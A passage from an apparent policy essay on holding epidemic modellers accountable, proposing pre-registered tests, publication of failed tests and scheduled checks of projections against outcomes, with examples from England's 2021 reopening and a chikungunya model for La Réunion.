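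Modellers have little reason to report failed tests, and a duty to publish them would address this. Modellers would have to register each test before running it, stating which outbreak they will use, which data they will hold back and how large an error counts as a failure. Otherwise they could try five epidemics and report only the one that fitted. Officials would also have to avoid dropping every team that admits a failure, or teams would soon stop admitting them. The AQuA Book describes a better response from the Department for Education. After an error in its school funding figures for 2024–25, the department published an independent review, which praised the team for its openness.

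The last proposal is to require somebody to compare every projection with what has happened by a set date. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* recommends that governments treat projections with "considerable scepticism" and reassess them against data as time passes. A review soon after England lifted its restrictions in July 2021 would have found hospital admissions above SAGE's upper limit. They stayed above it for about two weeks, but later peaked far below it. A single review may not be enough, since the chikungunya model for La Réunion passed its check at six weeks and went wrong afterwards.
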